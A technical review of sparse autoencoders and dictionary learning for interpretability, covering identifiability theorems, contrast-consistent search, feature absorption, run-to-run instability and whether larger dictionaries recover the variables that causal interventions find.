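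A second model could have exactly the same activations but later layers that do read u and v separately. For any given dictionary, an activation-only objective has the same value in both models, so training gives the same dictionary (or, with random starting points, the same range of dictionaries). For the second model, the two axes are exactly right. More data or a different sparsifier can't help, because nothing in the activations distinguishes the two models.

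A wider dictionary could contain both the axes and the diagonals, and labels could then select the right pair for each model. But for any angle in between, another model reads the plane at that angle. If N atoms are evenly spaced in the plane, some model's variable will lie 90/N degrees from the nearest atom. In a plane, this angle quickly becomes small as N grows, but in thousands of dimensions no feasible dictionary has an atom close to every direction.

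Defenders of dictionaries can reasonably reply that the example assumes the later layers read mixtures of the quantities that vary independently, and that training might seldom produce such models. The example gives no estimate of how common they are. Elhage and colleagues argue that one matrix multiplication can pick out a feature, but this doesn't settle the question, because one multiplication can pick out u + v as easily as u.

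The defender can also say that the model hasn't really computed A yet at this layer. If the next layer applies a nonlinear function to A, the result may have a sparse direction, and a dictionary trained there could find it. The carry may work like this, with the digits at one layer and the carry at the next. That would help a researcher who wants to find A somewhere in the model, but a dictionary trained at the original layer would still fail to match DAS there.

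Experiments on small models provide some evidence that SAE latents can lack the causal role their activations suggest. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. In one language, every operator comes before its arguments, so a model must track how many expressions are still missing to write a valid sequence. The researchers found an SAE latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. They then fixed it in turn at zero, its highest value and the negative of that value while the model completed a sequence. In the four reported examples, the model needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and it wrote the correct number under every setting. In a simple version of English, fixing a latent that was active only on adjectives barely changed which parts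 of speech the model produced.

These results fit the premise but don't establish it. Menon and colleagues chose the latents for their correlation with the grammar, so other latents in the same dictionaries might have had the right effect. The model may also have stored its count in several places, so changing one latent would leave the other copies intact. MIB's masks avoid the first problem because they select latents by their effect on the output.

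Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet shows the difference. Training on activations is like looking and weighing, and an interchange intervention is like using the magnet. In causal inference terms, an activation-only objective uses only associations, while DAS also uses the effects of interventions.

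The two-model example supports a stronger conclusion than the non-identifiability theorems do. No activation-only objective can guarantee that a dictionary of feasible size will match DAS on the variables used by every possible model, however sparse the activations are and even if labels select the latents. The conclusion doesn't extend to all unsupervised methods, since a loss can include the model's outputs without labels for the target. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, for example, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues accept that fully unsupervised learning isn't identifiable and prove recovery, under further assumptions, by adding information about classes of model behaviour.

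### The choice of target as missing information

Even if a dictionary contains the right latents, somebody still has to identify which of them represent the target. One way to do this without labels is to find a property that only the target has and build it into the loss. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find the knowledge in a language model, as distinct from what it outputs, and people often can't supply labels for that knowledge.

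Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the activation for each text and normalises the two groups separately, which removes much of the difference due to the final word. It then trains a linear probe p that gives each text a probability of being true. Write x⁺ for the text ending in "Yes" and x⁻ for the one ending in "No". The loss for each question is

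[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for giving both texts a probability near one half. The hope was that few features of a model other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can minimize the loss. If h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance by tossing a coin, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe reaches the lowest possible loss, and its answers reproduce h. With 20 questions there are 2²⁰ such rules, or about a million, and all have the same loss.

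A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. If we replace a probe's p with 1 − p for both texts of each question in any set, its answers to those questions are reversed but its loss stays the same. The theorem uses a version of the loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which corrects a bias in the original. So for any probe and any choice of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

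Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that the alternative probes exist as functions. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. The result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, which the theorems don't determine.

They therefore tested what training finds, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", picked at random. CCS and two standard unsupervised methods (principal component analysis and k-means clustering) had done well at telling positive reviews from negative ones on ordinary prompts, but did no better than chance once these words were added. The two standard methods separated the prompts by their last word instead. CCS also did this, with perfect accuracy, from many of its 50 random starting points.

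In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected something simpler, namely whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

The results varied across models. In the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect became clear only with five statements of Alice's view. On a topic-classification task, the two standard methods still found the topic in Chinchilla's activations despite "Banana" and "Shed". In T5-11B, every unsupervised method was near chance on that task, although logistic regression with labels solved it. The regression was scored on its own training data, which inflates its accuracy. The topic was linearly encoded in T5-11B but perhaps not prominent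 enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

These experiments are weaker evidence against dictionaries than against CCS. CCS returns a single direction, so a prominent distraction can displace the target. An SAE has thousands of latents and could have separate ones for the last word, Alice's opinion and the review. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted Chinchilla's activations, they could see them grouped by last word and, more faintly, by sentiment.

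Burns had already suggested that there might be only a few truth-like features, few enough for people to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs will be about as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency requirements to the loss wouldn't separate the truth from the rest.

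But the missing information can be small. Picking one latent from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, which 14 well-chosen yes-or-no labels could in principle supply. So if the right latent exists, supervised selection removes most of the need for labels that CCS was meant to avoid. The premise does rule out a guarantee that the dictionary can match supervised search without any labels. Descriptions of the latents are a weak substitute for labels because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, automatic descriptions can score highly even on random structure.

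Knowledge is also an unusually hard target for supervised search. Farquhar and colleagues note that people can label what they believe to be true, but there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, especially if it knows things that people don't. The carry digit and the position of an answer can be labeled without this difficulty.

### How much of the measured gap the argument explains

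Joshi and colleagues give the most direct recent statement of the argument. They cite both non-identifiability theorems to support the claim that unsupervised recovery of latents is impossible without additional structure. They argue that if several solutions fit equally well, no latent has a stable meaning, because a latent that represents speech in one solution may represent a blend of speech and music in another. In their view, training an SAE shows only that a sparse basis reconstructs the training data well, and calling its latents the model's concepts requires a further argument. A proof of identifiability would be one, and it would hold for any model size and any amount of data or compute.

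Joshi and colleagues apply this to Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes often generalise badly when the prompts change. They regard the poor generalisation as a failure of identification, because the SAE's training data didn't determine which features should generalise. The living-room latent that didn't activate on French text fits this explanation well, because sparsity doesn't favour a latent for the idea of a living room over one for the English phrase.

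Choosing the wrong one of two equally good solutions mixes up the latents but leaves the reconstruction as accurate as before, so it can't explain other parts of the measured gap. Smith and colleagues' probes did worse on SAE reconstructions than on the original activations, and in MIB, masked SAE latents at the best layer did worse than a whole-activation swap on the answer position. Better engineering might reduce those losses.

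Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analyzers, an unsupervised method, narrowly beat DAS on the continent variable. This is consistent with the theorems, which allow success when a method's assumptions happen to suit the data, but it contradicts the claim that an objective without the target can never find it. Joshi and colleagues don't make that claim. They treat the failures of SAEs as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better, and say that researchers shouldn't discard them.

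## When sparsity makes the underlying variables recoverable

The non-identifiability theorems allow recovery under extra assumptions, and dictionaries assume sparsity. Mathematicians have proved that if every activation is a sum of a few atoms, and the combinations vary enough, only one dictionary fits the data. This is the strongest theoretical reply to the claim that an activation-only objective can't find the right variables. It applies to a language model only if the model's activations meet these conditions and the target is one of the recoverable variables.

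### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we know the dictionary and want to find the code, which is the set of activity levels of the latents. The dictionary has three atoms in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. If only one latent is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines through the origin. Any nonzero activation lies on just one of these lines, so we can tell which latent is active and how strongly. The code is therefore unique even though there are three latents and only two dimensions.

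If two latents can be active, the activation (2, 1) has more than one code:

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2

Both codes have two latents with positive activity, so counting active latents can't distinguish them. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second, because its activity levels sum to 2.41 instead of 3, but the first could still have produced the activation.

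The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The three atoms above have a spark of 3, since no two lie on the same line but (1, 1)/√2 is a weighted sum of the other two. In general, codes with at most k active latents are unique if the spark is greater than 2k. Suppose two different codes z and z′ of this kind gave the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of 2k or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts a spark greater than 2k.

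In m dimensions the spark is at most m + 1, and atoms drawn at random almost always reach that limit. Random atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would therefore allow up to 1,152 active latents. Structured features can have a much lower spark. If the directions for the seven days of the week lie in a single plane, any three of them are linearly dependent, and a dictionary that contains them all has a spark of at most 3. The guarantee then covers only one active latent at a time.

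### Learning the atoms as well

Training a dictionary means finding the atoms and the codes together. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same spark condition is also enough to recover both, given suitable data. Under these conditions, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k active latents must have the same atoms, up to order and scale.

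The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose a dictionary has N atoms, each on a different line, and the data include one activation along each line. A second dictionary of N atoms that also uses one latent at a time needs an atom on each of these lines, so it must have exactly one on each. For larger k, activations with the same active latents span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough examples, the second dictionary has to reproduce all of these subspaces, and a combinatorial argument shows that its atoms must then match those of the first.

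The number of examples that counts as enough can be very large. One version of the theorem uses k + 1 random examples for every possible set of k active latents. This comes to about 400 million examples with 16,384 latents and k = 2, and about 10⁹⁸ with 4,096 latents and k = 40. These numbers are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary.

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that far fewer examples are enough to determine the latents in a narrower setting, where there are as many atoms as dimensions and the latents switch on independently. If two latents are each active on 10% of examples, a mixture of them is usually nonzero on about 19%. The true latents therefore have the sparsest activity across the dataset of any mixture of the coordinates. In n dimensions, a multiple of n log n examples makes the answer unique with high probability.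 For n = 2,304, n log n is about 18,000.

A unique answer is useful only if an algorithm can find it. Most dictionary learning methods can get stuck in poor solutions, but Spielman and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that provably succeeds with high probability. Ignoring constant factors, it needs n² log² n examples, or about 300 million for n = 2,304. Researchers already train SAEs on more examples than that, so the amount of data need not be an obstacle in principle. The algorithm also requires the average number of active latents to be at most on the order of √n, which is 48 here.

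A language model probably violates the assumptions of this setting, since it may have more features than dimensions and its features don't switch on independently. SAEs also have a much simpler encoder than classical dictionary learning methods. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery for an SAE in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active at once, provided no two atoms have a positive dot product. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. Its theorem identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, which may not be the set a person would choose.

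### Sparse variables in a trained network

All these theorems start from activations that are already sums of sparse variables. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training would produce such activations. In their setup, n hidden variables z generate an input through an unknown invertible function. They also determine the probability of each label y through a linear map followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

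p(y | z) = softmax(W*z)

A network converts the input into m numbers, h(z), and predicts the label as softmax(Uh(z)). The labels are the network's training targets, such as the next token for a language model, and z itself is unlabeled. The rank of W*, written n′, is the number of independent weighted sums of z that affect the labels.

If m is at least n′, the best possible network matches the true label probabilities exactly. For any two labels y and y′, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then be the same for both:

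(w_y − w_y′)·z = (u_y − u_y′)·h(z)

where w and u are rows of W* and U. The left side is linear in z, so h(z) must also be linear in z along every direction the readout uses. If m is smaller than n′, the network can't match the probabilities exactly, and the best h is generally nonlinear. In a test with eight hidden variables, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one whenever m was below eight. From eight upwards, both reached almost zero error.

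A linear h can still mix the variables. To separate them, Zhou and Klindt assume that the labels depend on z only through a compressed version A*z, which has n′ numbers instead of n. If at most k variables are active and the spark of A* exceeds 2k, no two values of z have the same compressed version. The trained network discards the same information as A*, so a sparse solver can recover each variable from the network's activations.

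The experiments support this only in part. Zhou and Klindt compressed 16 variables into eight dimensions, with one, two or three active at a time. A sparse solver that used the learned linear map recovered the variables almost perfectly in every case, while ordinary linear regression explained only about half of their variance. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which had to find the atoms itself, reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active and did notably worse when two or three were. Since the sparse solver could recover the variables, the shortfall came from the difficulty of learning the dictionary.

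The theorem also covers a milder kind of superposition than the one Elhage and colleagues studied. It assumes that the task needs no more dimensions than the network has, whereas Elhage and colleagues' network had to reconstruct five features from two dimensions. For a language model, this assumption would mean that the true next-token probabilities depend on the text through no more numbers than an activation contains. Zhou and Klindt's theorem about nonlinear encoders doesn't settle the case where the task needs more dimensions either, because it assumes that the hidden variables fill a region of space, and sparse variables don't.

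Zhou and Klindt also prove a stronger result for networks with exactly as many neurons as hidden variables. Each neuron represents a single variable if the variables and activations can't be negative, training favours small activations, and the variables are distributed in certain ways. When Zhou and Klindt flipped each variable's sign half the time, so that it could be negative, the match between neurons and variables fell from 0.99 to 0.05. The theorem doesn't explain why neurons did so well in MIB, because residual-stream coordinates can be negative.

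The theorems describe the layer just before the output, where the readout is linear, but researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extend a weaker kind of result to those layers. They show that two trained networks with the same outputs have nearly the same intermediate representations, up to rotation, reflection and shift. The match is closer when the later layers distort distances less. This helps explain why activations might be similar across training runs, but it doesn't imply that they are sparse.

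*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studies next-token prediction directly, treating concepts as hidden variables with discrete values. Under their assumptions, the final representation is approximately a linear function of the numbers log p(c | x), one for each combination c of concept values given the text x. These numbers are not sparse, since log p(c | x) is zero only if the text makes that combination certain. A model can therefore represent concepts linearly without meeting the sparsity condition. Liu and colleagues propose using supervised methods such as linear probes as an upper bound when judging how well SAE latents recover concepts.

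### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If the atoms were unique and training found them, two SAEs trained on the same data would learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

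Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to definite articles in legal and formal text. A single run therefore probably misses some meaningful features. Overlap between SAEs rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents.

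Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. After matching the atoms from different runs, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because an average of 0.80 can include many pairs below 0.7. But the two studies disagree about which design is more stable, as Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK.

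Song and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 16 true atoms in eight dimensions and three active at a time. The TopK SAE's atoms had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. They used 50,000 examples, while the version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem that they cite requires 940,800, which suggests that the theoretical requirement is much higher than necessary. However, they gave the TopK SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct k, and nobody knows either value for a language model.

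Run-to-run differences also matter for the measured gap. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. A different seed might have produced a better or worse latent for the answer position, and MIB's results for Gemma don't show how much the score would vary across seeds.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not give stable codes, using a construction much like the three atoms in a plane. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ½) and (½, 1), ignoring their lengths. The activation (3, 3) is three times the sum of the first two and twice the sum of the last two. Two encoders could use this same dictionary and reconstruct (3, 3) perfectly, yet activate entirely different latents. A researcher who swaps latents would get different results from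 the two encoders.

To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property from signal processing. A dictionary D has this property if, for every sufficiently sparse code z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. The spark condition requires only that the difference between two sparse codes doesn't map to zero. Restricted isometry also keeps the result from being close to zero, so small reconstruction errors can't easily turn one code into another. For the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, δ is 0.71, because the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2 but the activation it produces has a squared length of only 0.59.

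A dictionary of 4,096 latents contains about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40, too many to check. Nelson and colleagues instead require the property only for latents that are active on pairs of inputs drawn from the data, and call this the approximate restricted isometry property. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy it and reconstruct the data well, their atoms and codes nearly match, up to order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

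The theorem also requires enough variety in the data. For example, no two latents can always occur together, and the activity levels within each set of active latents must vary in all directions. When Nelson and colleagues later formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found that their original assumption about activity levels was too weak and replaced it.

They then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k largest values regardless of sign, so a latent can have negative activity. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty for violating approximate restricted isometry. The multistep version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. The table gives results for artificial data with random atoms and for activations from Pythia 160M. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in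 either.

| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active latents | Similarity of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia 160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

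On the artificial data, AbsTopK learned stable atoms but unstable codes. Its atoms had a similarity of 0.935 between runs, but less than half of the active latents overlapped. A slower sparse solver raised the overlap to 0.914 using the same atoms, so the encoder caused the instability. The multistep encoder removed almost all of it. The test put TopK at some disadvantage, though, because the true codes included negative values that a TopK latent can't represent.

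On Pythia, no version improved every measure. AbsTopK was the most stable but reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK. The multistep version cut the reconstruction error by 11%, but its atoms and active latents were slightly less stable than TopK's, although its activity levels agreed better between runs, with a relative difference of 0.30 instead of 0.49. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from training difficulties.

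Greater stability also didn't improve how well a few latents predict concepts specified in advance. TopK scored 0.909 on this test, and the other versions scored between 0.906 and 0.908. This result fits Nelson, Fumero and colleagues' distinction between statistical identifiability, where a method gives the same answer on every run, and structural identifiability, where that answer matches the variables that generated the data. Principal component analysis usually gives the same answer on each run, but we don't expect its components to be a model's variables. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how much they vary between seeds.

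### Feature absorption

A dictionary can also be wrong because the wrong answer is sparser. This happens when one feature implies another. Every appearance of the word "lion", for example, is also an appearance of a word that starts with L. Call "starts with L" the parent, with direction p, and "lion" the child, with direction c. Suppose the activation is p for other words starting with L and p + c for "lion". Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly:

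| Dictionary | Active latents for "lemon" | Active latents for "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms p and c | 1 | 2 |
| Atoms p and p + c | 1 | 1 |

The merged dictionary uses one fewer active latent on "lion", so a loss that counts active latents is lower. If the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the average number of active latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25. An L1 penalty is also lower for the merged dictionary. If p and c are orthogonal and all atoms have length one, the average sum of activations falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Researchers call this feature absorption because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction and the parent's latent is inactive on "lion".

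*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduces the effect in a small SAE with four latents and four true features. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) could be active only if another (the parent) was, absorption appeared. The uniqueness theorems don't apply to such data. Hillar and Sommer's examples would have to include some with the child but not the parent, and the word "lion" always starts with L. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

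The effect of absorption on a comparison with DAS depends on what the researcher swaps. Swapping the activity of the parent's latent will miss every "lion", but swapping everything along p could still work, because the atom p is still in the dictionary. The child is harder to isolate, because the atom for p + c lies 45 degrees from c. A researcher would need both atoms to span a subspace that contains c, and swapping that subspace would also change the parent.

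The loss can also merge features if it tolerates some reconstruction error. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a parent direction v and children v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are at right angles to v and to one another, and α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active together, giving each its own latent costs λk in sparsity and leaves no error. Using only the parent's latent costs λ in sparsity and α²k in error. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

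α²k + λ ≤ λk

With λ = 0.04 and four active children, this holds for any α up to about 0.17. The dictionary then doesn't represent any of the differences between the children.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a related problem in dictionaries with too few latents. In one test, a second feature was active on 20% of the inputs where the first was active, and never without it. An SAE with a single latent mixed part of the second feature into the first because this lowered the squared error, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't fix it. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent included part of the second with a negative sign. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, are one attempt to deal with hierarchies, where one feature occurs only with another.

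### Correlated concepts

Most concepts in text are related more loosely than "lion" and "starts with L". *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how much correlation between concepts a dictionary can tolerate. The researchers used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). This let them control how often a pair of values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

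Supervised probes matched the true concepts substantially better than any of the SAEs. Probes and one SAE design performed well until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5, and most methods got worse beyond that. The sparse shift autoencoder was the best unsupervised method and performed well until the concepts were perfectly correlated. Its advantage is consistent with the theory, though its training pairs also give it information that an ordinary SAE doesn't have.

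Besides correlation, another problem was that each concept was spread over many latents, even though most latents responded to just one concept. Probes kept improving substantially until they had at least 10 latents. This makes it harder to match DAS when k is small. A generous limit on k would have hidden the weakness, because the latents together contained nearly all the information about the concepts.

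Mueller, Lee and colleagues then steered the models by raising one latent per concept, chosen for its estimated effect on that concept. They measured selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the average was 0.25, so the side effects typically added up to several times the intended effect. This was true even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, and raising the correlation to 0.9 changed little. Some latents were much more selective than the average.

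The side effects were at least predictable, since steering two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The latents seemed to act on separate subspaces, but changing one still affected other concepts later in the model. The scores come from tests of single latents, so they don't show whether a set of 10 latents for the same concept would have been more selective.

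### Whether the target is among the recovered variables

An SAE that met every condition and recovered the one correct sparse dictionary would recover the variables that generated the activations, in the sense that the activations are sparse sums of those variables' directions. In the earlier example with two models, it would recover u and v whether the later layers use them separately or only through u + v and u − v. The recovery theorems are therefore consistent with the argument against activation-only objectives, and they help with a chosen target only if it is one of the generating variables.

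The language of a text or the country of a city is more likely to qualify than the carry in an addition. Language and country vary widely in ordinary text, and each could plausibly have its own sparse direction. The digits completely determine the carry, so data from correct additions never include 7 + 5 without a carry and can't contain every combination that Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses. On a dataset made up only of sums, the carry isn't sparse either, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce one.

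Nelson and colleagues' conditions are weaker because they don't require every combination. The sums 17 + 25 and 38 + 46 both have a carry but share no digits, and such variety helps separate the carry from the digits. A dictionary might therefore recover the carry from general text if the language model has computed it by the layer in question and represents it along a separate direction.

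## Whether larger dictionaries close the gap

Even a variable with its own sparse direction may be missing from a small dictionary, because training uses the limited latents for whatever reduces the loss most. The obvious remedy is a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic conjectured in 2023 that an SAE with enough latents might find a model's true features, and in 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs with millions of latents. Larger SAEs reconstruct activations better and find rarer concepts, but whether they come closer to the subspaces DAS finds is much less clear.

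### The case for scale

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When compute was divided optimally between more latents and longer training, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same proportion. The smallest SAE had a latent for popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, while the largest had one that responded mainly to that bridge. Engels, Smith and Tegmark note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that these SAEs learned concepts such as chemical elements and cities in a predictable order that depended on how often they occurred. A rare target may therefore need a large dictionary.

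Much of the extra capacity went unused, however. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, compared with 2% in the smallest, so 32 times as many latents gave only about 11 times as many live ones. Gao and colleagues mostly avoided this problem at OpenAI, and they fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, it is

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

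where L is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation. With k = 50, this becomes roughly

L = 1.68/n^0.18 + 0.19

The formula gives an error of 0.33 for 1 million latents and 0.27 for 16 million. Halving the first term takes about 46 times as many latents. The second term doesn't depend on n and already makes up 70% of the error at 16 million. This constant term describes the trend over sizes that people can train, but it can't be the true limit, since an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything.

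The remaining error affects the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its loss in predicting text rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

The best evidence in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" that larger dictionaries help to find chosen variables comes from 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, the paper fits a simple classifier to every latent separately and keeps the latent that predicts best. On GPT-2 Small, the best latent generally predicted better as the dictionary grew. Some of that improvement could come from having more latents to choose from.

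Reconstruction error also follows scaling laws in smaller settings. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits one to SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Menon and colleagues found another for their models of artificial grammars. In those models, latents could match a feature of the grammar without having any causal role. Reconstruction error can therefore follow a smooth scaling law even if the SAEs fail on interchange interventions.

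### How close random atoms come to a target

For an arbitrary target, extra latents help very little. Take a target direction u and an atom a, both of length one, in d dimensions. If a points in a random direction, the cosine a·u has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. The cosine is close to normally distributed, and the largest of K independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above the mean. The best cosine among K random atoms is therefore about

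√(2 ln K / d)

The best-aligned atom's cosine with the target comes to 0.09 for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, 0.11 for about a million and 0.12 for 34 million. An atom with a cosine of 0.11 captures only about 1% of the target's squared length. Using several atoms helps more than enlarging the dictionary, but the span of the 16 best-aligned atoms out of 16,384 has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the target.

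Even with perfectly placed atoms, covering every direction to within 45 degrees already takes at least 2¹¹⁵² atoms, or about 10³⁴⁷. Guaranteeing a cosine of at least 0.9 takes far more, because each atom then covers only the directions within about 26 degrees of it. Their share of the sphere of directions is less than s²³⁰³, where s = √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.436 is the sine of that angle, so the number of atoms must exceed

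(1/0.436)²³⁰³ ≈ 10⁸³⁰

The figures for random atoms assume that the atoms are unrelated to the target, and the figure of 10⁸³⁰ assumes that the target could point anywhere. Neither assumption is reasonable for a variable the model uses. Training places atoms where they help reconstruct activations, and a variable the model uses should affect those activations.

Trained atoms are also far from random. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Pythia 160M, 42% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in an SAE trained from another seed, whereas a typical latent's best match by chance would be only about 0.16. The covering calculation therefore doesn't settle whether a feasible dictionary could cover the much smaller set of variables that the model uses. But the figures for random atoms show that extra atoms barely improve the match to a target unless training steers them towards it.

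### Feature splitting and combined features

If a larger SAE kept the latents of a smaller one and added new ones, dictionaries would gradually become complete as they grew. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, by 18% at the first and 6% at the last. All eight SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens, and the larger ones may have needed more.

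Leask and colleagues then inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents whose atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. The second-smallest SAE had 657 such latents out of 1,536. One responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. This supports the case for larger dictionaries.

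The other latents resembled ones already in the smaller SAE. Adding them usually made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information, but replacing the old latents with them improved it on average. In some cases one broad latent had split into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three that covered letters, digits and encoded text. After a split, a researcher needs more latents to represent the original variable, which is a disadvantage when DAS represents it with a single direction.

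Some latents in larger SAEs were instead close to several latents in a smaller one, and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger dictionary is sparser. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares dictionaries of the same size.

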